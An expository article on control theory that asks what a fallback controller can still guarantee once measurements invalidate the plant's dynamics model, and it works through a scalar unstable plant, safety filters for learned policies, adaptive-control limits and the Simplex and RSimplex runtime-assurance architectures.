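# Sound fallback behavior after a dynamics model has been invalidated

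## What a safety guarantee assumes about the dynamics

Computer-controlled machines such as drones, cars and robot arms often carry more than one controller. The primary controller runs in normal operation and may well be a neural network too complicated to analyze fully. A fallback controller, usually much simpler, takes over when the primary controller or the model behind it can no longer be trusted. Control engineers can often prove that the combination keeps the machine safe, but every such proof starts from a mathematical description of how the machine moves and covers only machines that fit that description.

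Sometimes measurements in flight or on the road show that a machine does not match the dynamics model its safety proof assumes. Ice may have built up on a wing, or the designers may have got a number wrong. The proof no longer applies, but the machine still needs its next command. We need a few ideas from control theory to work out what a fallback can then rely on and what an engineer can still honestly claim about it.

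### The plant and its models

The plant is the physical system under control. Its state is the set of numbers that, together with future inputs, determines the plant's future behavior; for a car on a straight road, position and speed are enough. The input is what the controller chooses, such as the car's acceleration, within the limits of the engine and brakes. A dynamics model describes how the state changes with the input, usually as a differential equation dx/dt = f(x, u), where x is the state and u is the input.

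No model is exact, and Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2022) warn in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* that safety guarantees derived from a model are invalid when the real system deviates significantly from it. Engineers therefore prove safety for a whole family of models at once. This family, called the uncertainty set, contains all the dynamics or disturbances that the guarantee allows for. For instance, Fisac, Akametalu and colleagues (2017), in *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems*, modeled the vertical flight of a small quadrotor helicopter as simple motion under thrust and gravity, plus an unknown extra acceleration of up to 1.5 m/s² either way. A larger set is a weaker assumption and so more likely to be true, but the controller must cope with the worst member of the set, and it can do so from fewer states.

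*Data-Driven Identification of Uncertainty Sets with Conformance Guarantees* (Lützow, Kochenderfer and Althoff, 2026) points out that a property proved for the model carries over to the real system only if the model's uncertainty set is large enough to account for every deviation between the two. For safety properties, *Reachset-Conformant System Identification* (Lützow and Althoff, 2024) gives the exact requirement that, at each moment, every output the plant could produce must be among the outputs the model could reach. It adds that an engineer can check this for a finite number of measurements but can never prove it in general. The 2026 paper bounds the probability that the model will also cover behavior not yet measured. Those bounds concern new runs of the system that produced the data and don't extend to a plant that has broken since then, so the uncertainty set remains an assumption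 however much data went into it.

### Which states are recoverable

A safety constraint is a condition that the state must always meet, such as "do not touch the wall". A state can meet the constraint now even though a later violation is unavoidable. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving toward it at 100 miles per hour. The car satisfies the constraint because it has not hit the wall, but no brakes could stop it in time. In their worked version, the car can accelerate or brake at no more than one unit, so it can stop within a distance d only if its speed is at most √(2d).

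Permanent safety requires an invariant set, a set of states that the plant never leaves once inside, that lies wholly within the constraint. Some sets are invariant under a particular controller. Others are control invariant, which means that at least one controller within the actuator limits can keep the plant there. Nagumo's theorem, a foundation of the tutorial *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (Wang, Cohen and colleagues, 2026), provides a convenient test for control invariance. At every point on the edge of the set, some available input must make the state move inward or along the edge. The test depends on the dynamics f, so if the dynamics are different, the plant may be able to leave the same set.

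A fallback's recoverable set is the set of states from which it keeps the plant safe from then on, under its own assumptions. This set depends on the maneuver as well as the plant. *Policy Library CBF* (2026) compares three fallbacks for a vehicle that travels at 2 m/s and can accelerate at 0.5 m/s² along each axis: braking to a stop, swerving left, and swerving right. Braking takes 4 meters, so the vehicle cannot stop before an obstacle 3 meters ahead, but it might still swerve around it. From other states, only braking works. Replacing one fallback with another therefore adds some states to the recoverable set and removes others.

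### A one-dimensional example

A plant with a single number for its state shows most of this in a few lines. Let

dx/dt = a·x + u, with |u| ≤ 1 and the constraint |x| ≤ 2.5.

The constant a is positive, so the plant is unstable. Without input, x moves away from zero, and it moves faster the further it gets. The input can counter this motion with a magnitude of at most 1.

Suppose x is positive. The strongest opposing input is u = −1, which gives dx/dt = a·x − 1. If x is below 1/a, this is negative and the state moves back toward zero, speeding up as the drift weakens. If x equals 1/a, the drift and the input cancel and the state stays where it is. If x is above 1/a, the state keeps moving away from zero, and no other allowed input could bring it back because all of them oppose the drift less. The same holds for negative x with the signs reversed, so full opposing input brings the state back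 only if |x| < 1/a.

For a = 0.5 the recoverable set is |x| < 2, and for a = 1 it is |x| < 1. Both are smaller than the constraint set. With a = 0.5, a start at x = 2.2 satisfies the constraint with a margin of 0.3, but even under full opposing input the state follows x(t) = 2 + 0.2·e^(0.5t) and crosses 2.5 after about 1.8 time units. If a is below 0.4, 1/a exceeds 2.5 and every state that satisfies the constraint is recoverable.

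The example illustrates a general limit. In the lecture *Respect the Unstable*, Stein (1989) stressed that no controller with bounded inputs can stabilize an unstable system from every starting state. As the printed version explains (Stein, 2003), drift along an unstable direction grows with distance, so far enough out it exceeds what a bounded input can counteract. A limit on how fast the input can change has a similar effect. Stein simulated a controller for the X-29, an experimental airplane whose instability corresponds to an a of up to 6 per second. Small commands produced ordinary responses. Larger ones drove the control surfaces to their maximum rate, and commands only slightly larger than those made the simulated airplane diverge.

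### Letting a learned policy act under a check

Reinforcement learning trains a controller, called a policy, by trial and error. The policy acts, receives a score, and changes to score better. On a real machine, errors can be expensive, so safe reinforcement learning commonly adds a safety filter. Wang and colleagues describe this filter as having a fallback policy, a monitor that decides whether a proposed action preserves safety, and a rule for overriding the action if it does not. The safety proof concerns only the filter, so it holds for any learned policy.

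Fisac and colleagues tried this on their quadrotor with a policy whose weights all started at zero. The policy initially let the vehicle drop. At the edge of the computed safe set, the filter commanded full thrust, and the quadrotor stopped short of the floor. After about a minute of such interventions, the policy was roughly tracking its target heights, and the quadrotor had not crashed.

The filter needs a model to locate that edge. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall, 2026) counts a state as recoverable if the learned policy can take one step and the backup can then bring the plant, within a fixed number of steps and without a violation, into a set that the plant never leaves under the backup. The method learns the dynamics from data as it runs, but it takes that set and a bound on the disturbances as given. *Robust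 Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) observes that such filters, which it calls shields, typically assume knowledge of the safety-relevant dynamics that is seldom available in practice. Its method estimates sets of transition probabilities from samples, wide enough to contain the true ones with high confidence, and guards against the worst case within them. In the paper's experiments, shields built on single best estimates could violate safety and the robust shields did not, but this result depends on the samples having come from the environment in which the policy will act.

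All of these guarantees are conditional. If the true dynamics lie in the uncertainty set and the plant starts in the recoverable set, the constraint holds from then on. For the scalar plant with a between 0.3 and 0.5, the filter has to plan for a = 0.5, and its guarantee covers |x| < 2. If a is actually 1, the theorem is still true but doesn't apply to this plant.

### What invalidation shows

Invalidation is the finding that observed behavior is inconsistent with every member of the uncertainty set. *Guaranteed Model-Based Fault Detection in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Harirchi and Ozay, 2016) defines it through the consistency set, the set of all combinations of states, noise values and parameter values that would reproduce the recorded inputs and outputs under the model. If the consistency set is empty, no member of the uncertainty set can have produced the record. For a probabilistic model,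 invalidation shows only that the record would be very improbable under every member, so a false alarm is possible.

In the earlier scalar plant example, a is assumed to lie between 0.3 and 0.5, and a sensor measures dx/dt to within 0.1. Under this assumption, when the state is 0.8 and the input is zero, dx/dt should be between 0.24 and 0.40, so the sensor should read between 0.14 and 0.50. It reads 0.80, which invalidates the assumption.

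The failed test doesn't show which assumption was wrong, because the sensor's error bound was also part of the test. If the engineers had allowed an error of 0.5, the same reading would not have invalidated the model. *Validating Predictions of Unobserved Quantities* (2014) discusses a calibrated physical model that failed to match its data. It concludes that the test had invalidated only the combination of the physical model and its description of uncertainty, and that the same physical model could make valid predictions with a better description. Strictly, then, invalidation places the truth outside the assumed set, where the set includes everything assumed about noise and disturbances.

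It does not say where outside. Even if the reading of 0.80 is exact, it has several explanations:

| What may have happened | States recoverable with full opposing input |
|---|---|
| a is really 1 | −1 < x < 1 |
| a is 0.5, and a steady push adds 0.4 | −2.5 ≤ x < 1.2 |
| a is 0.5, and a brief push of 0.4 has already ended | −2 < x < 2 |

At x = 1.1, the plant is lost under the first explanation but not under the other two. Further measurements could distinguish between them, but that estimation takes time. Harirchi and Ozay count it as an advantage that their method detects a fault without a model of it, since a system can fail in infinitely many ways. However, the alarm alone does not describe the new dynamics. The absence of an alarm does not prove that there is no fault either, because the method cannot detect a fault whose behavior the healthy model could also have produced.

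A plant can stay safe after its model has been invalidated. If the true a is 0.1 and the sensor reads 0.08, the reading also refutes the assumed range, but the plant is easier to control than assumed and the whole constraint set is recoverable. Fisac and colleagues prove a more general result using a safety value for each state, which is roughly the margin the plant would keep in the worst case. If the disturbance bound is correct along a single contour where that value is zero or higher, their safe controller keeps the plant inside the contour, even if the bound is wrong elsewhere. If the bound is correct at a given state with probability q, the safe action keeps the safety value from falling there with probability at least q. The probability can exceed q because a disturbance outside the bound may happen to push in a harmless direction.

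In one test, experimenters switched on a fan near the floor, which the model did not account for, while a quadrotor followed a slow up-and-down path. Without a check on the model, the vehicle flew into the disturbed air and struck the ground repeatedly. With the check, falling confidence in the model triggered the safe controller early, and the vehicle stayed out of the region for the rest of the flight. The safe controller still came from the old model, but it worked because the airflow was strongest near the floor and the vehicle could retreat upward, where the old model was still about right. The real-time check carries only a local guarantee, so the method's success here does not prove that such a retreat always exists.

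### What makes a fallback sound

A fallback is sound if its safety claim follows from assumptions that the evidence has not refuted and covers the state where the fallback starts. In the scalar plant, there may be no fallback that meets both conditions. Suppose the filter's model has a = 0.5, the true value is a = 1, and the alarm comes at x = 1.5. The old claim covers that state, since 1.5 is below 2, but it rests on a refuted assumption. A claim that allows for a up to 1 is consistent with the evidence but covers only |x| < 1, so no sound fallback is left. Full opposing input is still the best available action, as it would be under either value of a. It would have brought the state back to zero in about 2.8 time units if a were 0.5, but with a = 1 the state crosses the constraint after 1.1 time units.

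So soundness depends on the claim and the starting state, and the timing of the alarm can decide whether a fallback is sound. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learning machines that act in the physical world, requires a justified recoverable region before a switch and enough lead time to cover delays in sensing and switching. The available lead time can be short. If a = 1 and the state is 0.8, the plant leaves the recoverable set in 0.22 time units with zero input, and in 0.11 if the primary controller is pushing outward at full strength.

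An engineer could try to prepare for this by assuming less from the start. Allowing a to be as large as 2 shrinks the covered states to |x| < 0.5, and allowing it to be as large as 10 shrinks them to |x| < 0.1. If a has no upper limit, the engineer can't guarantee a return from any state except zero.

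## Whether every fallback needs a model

In the scalar plant, every claim about a fallback depended on an upper limit for a, and an alarm can refute any such limit. An engineer might therefore want a fallback that assumes nothing about the dynamics. A regress argument concludes that there is no such thing:

1. A claim that a fallback will keep the plant safe rules out some future behavior, so it must restrict how the inputs affect the state.
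2. Any such restriction is a dynamics model, even if a very loose one.
3. This model may be wrong, just as the primary controller's model was.
4. Therefore no fallback is safe unconditionally.

The same argument applies to a second fallback, kept ready in case the first one's model fails, and to a third. The conclusion that every fallback needs a model is correct, but it is weaker than it sounds.

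### Testing the premises

Suppose an engineer has a complete record of a plant's past behavior but assumes only that its next state depends on its current state and input. If the plant is in a new state, or receives an input it has not received in this state before, the record does not limit what happens next. Some function fits the whole record and still gives a next state that violates the constraint. An exact repetition would help only if the dynamics had not changed since, and an alarm gives the engineer reason to doubt that. So premise 1 holds unless no state could violate the constraint. Fisac and colleagues likewise write that guarantees about a system's evolution inevitably require some knowledge of the causal mechanisms behind it, and add that a robot's designer always has some such knowledge.

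Premise 2 can hold even for controllers that engineers call "model-free," which look like counterexamples. In reinforcement learning, the term means only that the algorithm learns a policy without estimating the dynamics. A policy's good results in one environment are still evidence that it will work in another only if the two behave alike.

High-gain adaptive control is a harder case. Berger, Ilchmann and Ryan (2023), in *Funnel control*, explain it with the plant

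dx/dt = a·x + b·u,

where the controller knows neither a nor b, only that b is positive. It applies u = −k·x and lets the gain k grow at the rate x². While the state is away from zero, k keeps rising. Once b·k exceeds a, the state starts to shrink, and k then levels off. This works for every value of a, so nobody has to supply a number.

But the proof assumes that the plant is linear, that b is positive, that nothing disturbs the plant and that the input can be as large as necessary. Berger and colleagues construct a bounded disturbance under which the gain grows forever. They also show that if a is positive and the input cannot exceed û, success requires a·|x₀| ≤ b·û, where x₀ is the starting state. For b = 1 and û = 1, this means |x₀| ≤ 1/a, the same limit as before. Showing that the controller is safe therefore requires a value for a, even though running it does not. Berger and colleagues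 call conditions such as "b is positive" structural assumptions. These assumptions define an uncertainty set by its form instead of by numbers, so premise 2 still holds.

Premise 3 is ambiguous. It may mean that measurements can never prove the fallback's model, which is true of every model. Or it may mean that there is evidence against the fallback's model, which does not follow from the first failure, because a measurement that refutes a ≤ 0.5 may be consistent with a ≤ 1. The regress therefore rules out an unconditional guarantee, which the primary controller never had either. The practical difficulty is finding an assumption weak enough to be consistent with the evidence but strong enough to determine what to do.

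### A plant whose input may work backwards

Sometimes no such assumption is available. Consider the plant

dx/dt = a·x + s·u, with |u| ≤ 1,

where the controller knows a but not whether s is +1 or −1, perhaps because someone has wired a motor backwards. If it knew s, the recoverable set would again be |x| < 1/a, and at exactly x = 1/a it could at least hold the plant still. At that edge dx/dt = 1 + s·u:

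| Input u | dx/dt if s = +1 | dx/dt if s = −1 |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0 | 2 |
| −0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| +1 | 2 | 0 |

The two rates, 1 + u and 1 − u, add up to 2, so at least one of them is 1 or more. Whatever the controller does first, at least one of the two plants moves outward and is lost, and doing nothing loses both. The controller could save either plant if it knew which one it had, but by the time a sensor reveals a wrong choice, the state has already crossed the edge.

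Further inside, the controller has time for a test. Let a = 1, and suppose the sensor takes 0.1 time units to measure dx/dt, with an error of up to 0.1. If the controller tests at full strength and pushes the wrong way, the state goes from x₀ to (x₀ + 1)·e^0.1 − 1, which stays below 1 only if x₀ is below 0.81. A weaker test can be used closer to the limit. An input of strength v makes the rates of the two plants differ by 2v, so the measurement is accurate enough to distinguish them if v exceeds 0.1. With v just above 0.1, the plant is recoverable from any state up to about 0.89. Zero input would disturb the state even less, but the measurement would then give no information about s.

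### Limits on what feedback can handle

Control theorists have studied unknown input directions since the early 1980s. Stephen Morse conjectured that no smooth adaptive controller could stabilize dx/dt = a·x + b·u for every a and every nonzero b. Roger Nussbaum disproved this in *Some remarks on a conjecture in parameter adaptive control* (1983). In the version that Berger and colleagues prove, the controller applies u = N(k)·x with N(k) = k²·cos k, and k again grows at the rate x². As k rises, N swings between positive and negative values of increasing size, so the controller pushes one way and then harder the other way. Integrating the dynamics from the starting gain k₀ gives

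x² = x₀² + 2b·∫N(k) dk + 2a·(k − k₀).

If k grew without bound, the integral term would eventually make the right-hand side negative, whatever the sign of b. A square can't be negative, so k must stay bounded, and x then tends to zero.

The theorem gives no advance bound on the peak of |x|. Suppose k starts at zero and b is 1 or −1. By the time k reaches 1, x² has passed 2a, so the peak grows without limit as a does. Even for a = 1 and x₀ = 1, the formula gives a peak of about 2.3 if b = 1 and about 7.1 if b = −1, and in the second case the input reaches about 140. A plant that had to keep |x| ≤ 2.5 would have failed with b = −1, and one limited to |u| ≤ 1 could not have followed the commands.

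Related controllers can do much worse. Fu and Barmish (1986), in *Adaptive Stabilization of Linear Systems Via Switching Control*, simulated one whose state started at x = 1 and peaked at 300,000. They also showed that an arbitrarily small but persistent measurement error can destabilize controllers of Nussbaum's type. Brogliato (1992) called the transient behavior of such schemes "quite violent". Fu and Barmish limited the overshoot by making a stronger assumption, that the set of possible plants is closed and bounded. Their controller works through a finite list of gains that covers this set, and the state never exceeds a fixed multiple of its starting value.

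Funnel controllers, developed later, keep the error within limits that the designer chooses in advance, even if the sign of b is unknown. Their gain rises toward infinity as the error approaches the limit, so N(k) takes very large values of both signs before the error reaches it. *Funnel control of nonlinear systems* (2020) allows any continuous N that takes every real value. Funnel control in this form assumes an unlimited input, so it is consistent with the example at x = 1/a.

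A digital controller can also infer the sign from past data. *Minimax Adaptive Control for a Finite Set of Linear Systems* (Rantzer, 2020) presents a controller that always acts on whichever sign fits that data better, and proves a bound on how much disturbances can raise the cost. The example is a double integrator, essentially a mass pushed by a force, which no linear feedback can stabilize if the sign is unknown. From one starting state, the bound on the cost is 155, compared with about 21 for a controller that knows the sign. In one simulation the sign flipped after ten steps, and the controller took longer to adapt than it had at the start because the earlier data still supported the old sign. The same problem arises when a plant has just broken. The bound also assumes no limits on the input or the state.

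What if the controller is ignorant of more than a sign? Xie and Guo (2000), in *How much Uncertainty can be Dealt with by Feedback?*, studied the discrete-time plant

y(t+1) = f(y(t)) + u(t) + w(t+1),

where y is a single number, w is noise with an unknown bound, and f is an unknown function. They measured the uncertainty by a slope L, which roughly means that |f(x) − f(y)| ≤ L·|x − y| + c for some constant c. The controller may use any rule based on past measurements. If L is below 3/2 + √2, about 2.91, a single rule keeps the plant bounded for every such f. At or above this value, every rule fails for some f, whatever the starting state.

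Under the rule that works, the controller predicts f at the current state by reusing the response recorded at the nearest state it has visited. If that state is too far away for its response to be trusted, the controller aims for the middle of the range visited so far, where its data will be most useful next time. The prediction can be wrong by as much as L times the distance to the nearest visited state, so when L is large, one error can carry the plant so far from its past states that the next error is larger.

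Xie and Guo's theorem concerns boundedness, which is weaker than safety. Below the limit, the state stays within some range, but the engineer can't choose that range. The setting also favors the controller, because the input's effect is known exactly and its size is unlimited. Li and Guo's *A New Critical Case for Adaptive Nonlinear Stabilization* examines a related plant in which f is known up to a constant factor and grows like |x|^b. Feedback can stabilize that plant for b below 4 if the input's coefficient is known, but only for b below 3 if it is unknown, even though all the allowed coefficients have the same sign.

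The theorem shows only that, above the limit, every rule fails for at least one f. Further knowledge can exclude that f, so a plant above the limit may still be stabilizable. Xie and Guo proved a higher limit for functions with a known symmetry, where one measurement also gives the value at the mirror-image state. Measuring and correcting more often also helps. Guo's *Exploring the Capability and Limits of the Feedback Mechanism* reports that, for a continuous plant measured and corrected at intervals of h, stabilization is possible in general if L·h is below log 4, about 1.39, and impossible if it is above 7.53, where L limits how fast f grows with distance from zero.

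The limit on L falls toward 1 as the number of state variables grows. Liu (2026), in *A Game-Theoretic Characterization of Feedback Capability for Fully Coupled Vector-Valued Nonparametric Systems*, proved that a sharp limit exists in every dimension. It is at least 1.4 for two variables, below 1.141 for a hundred and below 1.02 for a thousand. A plant with L below 1 stays bounded without control, because each step shrinks distances apart from an added constant. So in high dimensions, feedback based only on L can handle little more than plants that would stay bounded anyway. Liu also gives a nearest-neighbor rule that uses neither L, f nor a noise bound. The rule seems as model-free as a controller can be, but its guarantee holds only below a stated value of L.

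Linear plants avoid this limit, but their state can grow very large while a controller learns them. *Black-Box Control for Linear Dynamical Systems* (Chen and Hazan, 2020) proves that for every controller there is a plant x(t+1) = A·x(t) + B·u(t), with A and B unknown, on which its start-up loss is exponential in the size of the system, even without noise. In the construction, the input acts directly on every state variable and A is a random matrix with d rows and columns. Each step shows how A acts on only one or two new directions, so after d/8 steps most of A is still unknown. With high probability, the squared length of the part of the state that the controller can't predict doubles at every step. A controller that knew A could apply u = −A·x and bring the state to zero in one step.

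This result is a worst case over large systems. It does not apply to a plant with one or two state variables, and it measures cost, with no constraint on the state. Chen and Hazan also give an algorithm that learns to control such plants, given bounds on the matrices and on how well the input can steer the state. The algorithm uses exponentially large test inputs, and the paper leaves open whether smaller ones would work.

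Later work found that the data needed to stabilize a plant depends more on its number of unstable directions, those in which it drifts away by itself, than on its total number of directions. *On the Sample Complexity of Stabilizing LTI Systems on a Single Trajectory* (2022) gives an algorithm that needs more data as the number of unstable directions grows. *Learning to Stabilize Unknown LTI Systems on a Single Trajectory* (2024) extends the approach to random noise and avoids the full exponential growth if the unstable part is small. The comparison in *Learning Stabilizing Controllers for Unstable Linear Quadratic Regulators from a Single Trajectory* (2020) may be the most useful for a fallback. It finds that lacking a stabilizing controller raises the cost exponentially, while having a suboptimal one raises it only linearly. A crude fallback that stabilizes the changed plant is therefore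 very valuable while the system relearns its dynamics.

### Four replies to the regress

An engineer who accepts the regress can still choose what the fallback assumes and what to claim for it.

The fallback can assume strictly less than the primary controller did. If the refuted model had a ≤ 0.5, the fallback can allow a ≤ 1, or an input of either sign. Weaker assumptions make the recoverable set smaller. In the example with a = 1, not knowing the sign removed the states between 0.89 and 1 from the recoverable set. A series of nested model sets can repeat this step several times, but the wider sets can also fail, and eventually the recoverable set no longer contains the current state.

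A fallback can also rely on different assumptions from the failed model. For example, a drone whose rotor model has failed may carry a parachute, whose safe use depends on height, air resistance and the canopy opening. An alarm about the rotors is not evidence that any of these conditions will fail. But the independence of the two sets of assumptions is itself an empirical claim, and a single shared cause can make it false.

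A third reply keeps the assumptions modest by claiming less. The claim may cover only a short time. In the setting of Fisac and colleagues, the unmodeled part of the dynamics is a disturbance that depends on the state. If it now lies inside its assumed bound by a margin m, it will stay inside for at least

m / ((L₁ + L₂)·C),

where L₁ and L₂ limit how quickly the disturbance and the bound vary from one state to the next, and C limits how fast the state can move. With m = 0.5, L₁ + L₂ = 1 and C = 2, the model remains good for a quarter of a time unit. A speed limit alone also supports a brief claim. If nothing can move x faster than 5, a plant at x = 0.8 needs at least 0.34 time units to reach 2.5, whatever the input and whatever its sign. The engineer then has to say what happens after that.

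Alternatively, the engineer can claim that the fallback works with some probability. If s is +1 with probability 0.9, then u = −1 holds the plant at x = 1/a with probability 0.9. The engineer has to estimate that probability, and records from before the failure may be a poor guide. Or the engineer can claim only that the fallback reduces the damage. A driver who can't stop before a wall can still brake to hit it more slowly, which accepts some damage and still assumes that the brakes slow the car.

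Finally, the engineer can rely on limits that are rarely in doubt, such as conservation of energy or a motor's maximum force. These are still assumptions about the dynamics, but an alarm about drag or friction coefficients doesn't invalidate them. However, they often don't identify a safe action. In the unknown-sign example, |u| ≤ 1 holds for both plants, so it doesn't determine which way to push. An energy limit bounds a machine's speed only if the engineer has counted every source of energy, including wind and the slope of the ground.

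## The Simplex architecture and the plant model inside its backup controller

Most working fallbacks assume far more than an energy limit. The widely used Simplex architecture relies on a model of the whole plant. Crenshaw (2008) credits the architecture to *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, a 2001 article by the computer scientist Lui Sha. Engineers now also apply it to learned controllers. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) recommends it because engineers cannot anticipate everything a learning-enabled system will do, however much they design and test before deployment.

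### Simple software that checks complex software

In *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, Sha explains the idea with sorting. Suppose programmers have proved that a slow program sorts correctly but can't prove the same of a faster one. They can let the fast program rearrange the list, check in one pass that the result is in order, and run the slow program if the check fails or the fast program takes too long. The output is always correct, whatever errors the fast program contains. Running several copies of the fast program would be less useful because, as *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) points out, copies share design errors.

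It is harder to check a controller, since there may be no way to tell whether a single command is correct. Sha's solution is to check where the command would take the plant. In each control period, the system goes through these steps:

1. The primary controller, which nobody has verified, proposes a command.
2. A decision module uses the plant model to predict the state one period later.
3. If the predicted state lies in the recoverable set of the verified backup controller, the command goes to the actuators.
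4. Otherwise the backup takes over, while the plant is still in a state from which it can recover.

Sha's example from practice is the Boeing 777, whose normal controller is elaborate software written for that airplane. Its secondary controller uses control laws from the older Boeing 747, which had been in service for over 25 years. The normal controller should keep the 777 within the range of states that the secondary controller can stabilize. The 747's long record is good evidence that its control laws contain few errors, but not that they would work if damage changed the 777's dynamics.

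### Computing the recoverable set

Engineers often compute the recoverable set from a Lyapunov function V, which assigns each state a number that is zero at the target state and positive everywhere else. V falls as the plant moves under the backup controller, much as friction reduces the energy of a swinging pendulum. If V falls everywhere on the edge of the region V ≤ c, the state can't leave that region.

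For a linear model dx/dt = A·x + B·u with the backup u = K·x, the usual choice is V = xᵀPx, where the matrix P solves

P(A + BK) + (A + BK)ᵀP = −Q

for some positive-definite matrix Q. The region V ≤ 1 is then an ellipsoid. It satisfies a constraint of the form cᵀx ≤ 1 exactly when cᵀP⁻¹c ≤ 1, so a computer can search for the largest ellipsoid that meets every constraint. The plant model enters through A and B. If the real plant has a different A, V may rise where the calculation says it falls.

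*Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems* (Adhikary and Dey, 2026) adds a deadline. The backup must bring the plant from anywhere in a safe region back to a smaller preferred region within N steps. This requires V to shrink by at least the fraction 1 − (r/R)^(2/N) in every step, where R is the distance from the target to the farthest point of the safe region and r is the distance from the target to the nearest edge of the preferred region. With R = 2, r = 0.5 and N = 10, the fraction is about 24%. Adhikary and Dey mention wear and modeling errors as reasons for using learned primary controllers, but they compute the backup from a linearized model that they take as given. If wear changes the plant enough, the deadline guarantee can fail along with the ellipsoid's.

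### A correct switch to a backup that fails

In the scalar plant, V = x² serves as a Lyapunov function. Under full opposing input it changes at the rate

dV/dt = 2|x|·(a|x| − 1),

which is negative inside the recoverable set found earlier, |x| < 1/a. Suppose engineers have certified the backup for a = 0.5, a software fault makes the primary controller push outward, and the decision module switches to the backup at x = 1.5. If a is 0.5, V falls at a rate of 0.75. If a is really 1, V rises at a rate of 1.5 and, as in the earlier example, the state passes 2.5 after about 1.1 time units.

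No software failed after the switch. Sha asks engineers to verify that errors in the complex software can't corrupt the backup, that the backup runs on time, and that it works correctly despite the faults in "a given fault model". All three conditions may hold here, because the fault model covered errors in the primary controller's software but not changes in *a*.

The same can happen with a backup as simple as braking. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) describes a small simulated rover with a top speed of 0.8 m/s, whose backup brakes at 1.6 m/s². Its stopping distance is v²/(2·1.6), or 0.2 m at top speed, and the decision module adds another 0.2 m for safety. If the brakes delivered only half the assumed deceleration, the rover would need 0.4 m to stop and would use up the whole safety distance. At a quarter of the assumed deceleration, it would need 0.8 m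 and hit the obstacle.

*Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (Jäger, Friedrich et al., 2025) concludes that the assumptions behind the backup's guarantee must be represented explicitly in the decision module, since the module can rely on the backup only while they hold. In the original design, the decision module monitors the state but does not test the model.

### RSimplex

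Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha (2018), in *RSimplex*, add such a test, together with a backup that tolerates some changes in the plant. They write the dynamics as

dx/dt = A·x + B·u + f(x, t),

where A and B are the known model and f is everything that the model leaves out. In a healthy plant f is small. Each physical failure replaces it with a different and usually larger f. If a changes from 0.5 to 1 in the scalar plant, for example, f becomes 0.5·x.

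An uncertainty monitor estimates f, which equals dx/dt − A·x − B·u. Computing dx/dt from measurements would amplify noise, so the monitor calculates a smoothed version of f from x and u alone. Wang and colleagues prove that its output equals f passed through a low-pass filter, which removes rapid variations. This holds whatever commands the primary controller sends, so faulty software doesn't distort the estimate.

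Either of two rules can trigger the switch to the backup. The monitor rule assumes that in a healthy plant the size of f is at most l₀·‖x‖ + b₀, for known constants l₀ and b₀. Given the recent states, this bound limits the size of the monitor's output. No healthy plant could produce an output above that limit, so this rule tests for invalidation. The envelope rule comes from the original Simplex design and triggers the switch when the state reaches the edge of the safety envelope and is moving outward.

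The robust backup applies u = K·x minus the estimate of f, which cancels most of the unmodeled effect. Its proof compares the plant with an ideal model that has the same A, B and K but no f. Both start in the same state, and the plant's state stays within some distance ε of the ideal model's. Engineers therefore compute an ellipsoid for the ideal model and shrink it by ε to get the safety envelope. If the plant's state is inside the smaller ellipsoid when the backup takes over, it stays inside the larger one.

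The distance ε grows with the severity of the failures the design allows for, and if ε is too large, no envelope is left. A faster filter cancels more of f and makes ε smaller, but it can leave the controller closer to instability. RSimplex can instead use a backup based on L1 adaptive control, which estimates f differently and has a similar guarantee.

Engineers have to size the envelope for the worst allowed failure before any failure has happened. In the scalar plant, that would mean allowing for values of a up to 1 and using the envelope |x| < 1. The safety proof depends on this larger uncertainty set, and the monitor mainly helps by making the switch earlier and the recovery faster.

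The guarantee has three stated assumptions:

- Bounds on f are known in advance for every failure that may occur.
- At least some minimum time passes between one failure and the next.
- No sensor or actuator fails. (The monitor and the backup use the same state measurements, which raises the problem of shared failures.)

The plant is written so that a failure can change f but not B, which excludes the plant with a motor wired backwards. The proof also assumes the input can be arbitrarily large. Even with a better estimate of f, it would not apply to the scalar plant at x = 1.5 with a = 1, where the drift exceeds the strongest allowed input.

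### Testing RSimplex

Wang and colleagues tested the design in simulations, one of which used an inverted pendulum, a rod balanced upright on a moving cart. At t = 4 they changed the cart's friction coefficient, as damage to its wheels might. The monitor's output crossed its threshold almost at once, even though the primary controller was sending random commands. When the robust backup was available, the state briefly oscillated slightly, then returned to the target without breaking a constraint.

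Further tests used a model of an aircraft's pitching motion. In 5,000 runs with different starting states and failure times, the monitor detected 99.9% of the failures within 0.2 seconds. It missed a failure that made f oscillate 150 times per second, because the filter removed most of the oscillation. The envelope rule would still trigger the switch in that case, but later. As the theory predicts, the monitor gave no alarm when the primary controller made a healthy aircraft unstable by sending it random commands. An alarm from the monitor therefore points an engineer to a failure in the plant rather than in the software.

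In another run, the primary controller began sending random commands at 0.25 seconds, and the dynamics changed at 1 second and again at 2 seconds. The envelope rule switched to the backup at 0.56 seconds, and the backup brought the aircraft back to equilibrium despite both changes. The state briefly left the smaller ellipsoid on the way but stayed inside the larger one.

These simulations show that the method works when its assumptions hold, but they can't show whether real damage to an aircraft would stay within bounds that engineers specified beforehand. Wang and colleagues also note that a serious failure may change the constraints, which RSimplex treats as fixed.

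### Checking the backup's plans during operation

Simplex also requires a backup that engineers can verify in advance, and no direct method exists for constructing one for nonlinear plants. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi et al., 2021) removes this requirement. At each step, the primary controller outputs a command, and the backup produces a plan, a list of commands beginning with that one. The decision module simulates the plan. If the plant would stay safe to the end of the list, and then forever while repeating the last command, the module stores the plan and carries out its first command. Otherwise, it discards the plan and continues with the one it stored earlier.

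The safety proof is short. The system starts with a safe plan and can replace it only with another safe plan, so it always has a safe plan to follow. The proof holds even if both controllers are faulty.

This approach uses the plant model in the simulation instead of in an offline proof. Mehmood and colleagues state that their checks "assume an accurate system model" and point out that offline proofs need one too. But a stored plan can be more sensitive to model errors than a verified backup, because a fixed list of commands doesn't respond to new measurements.

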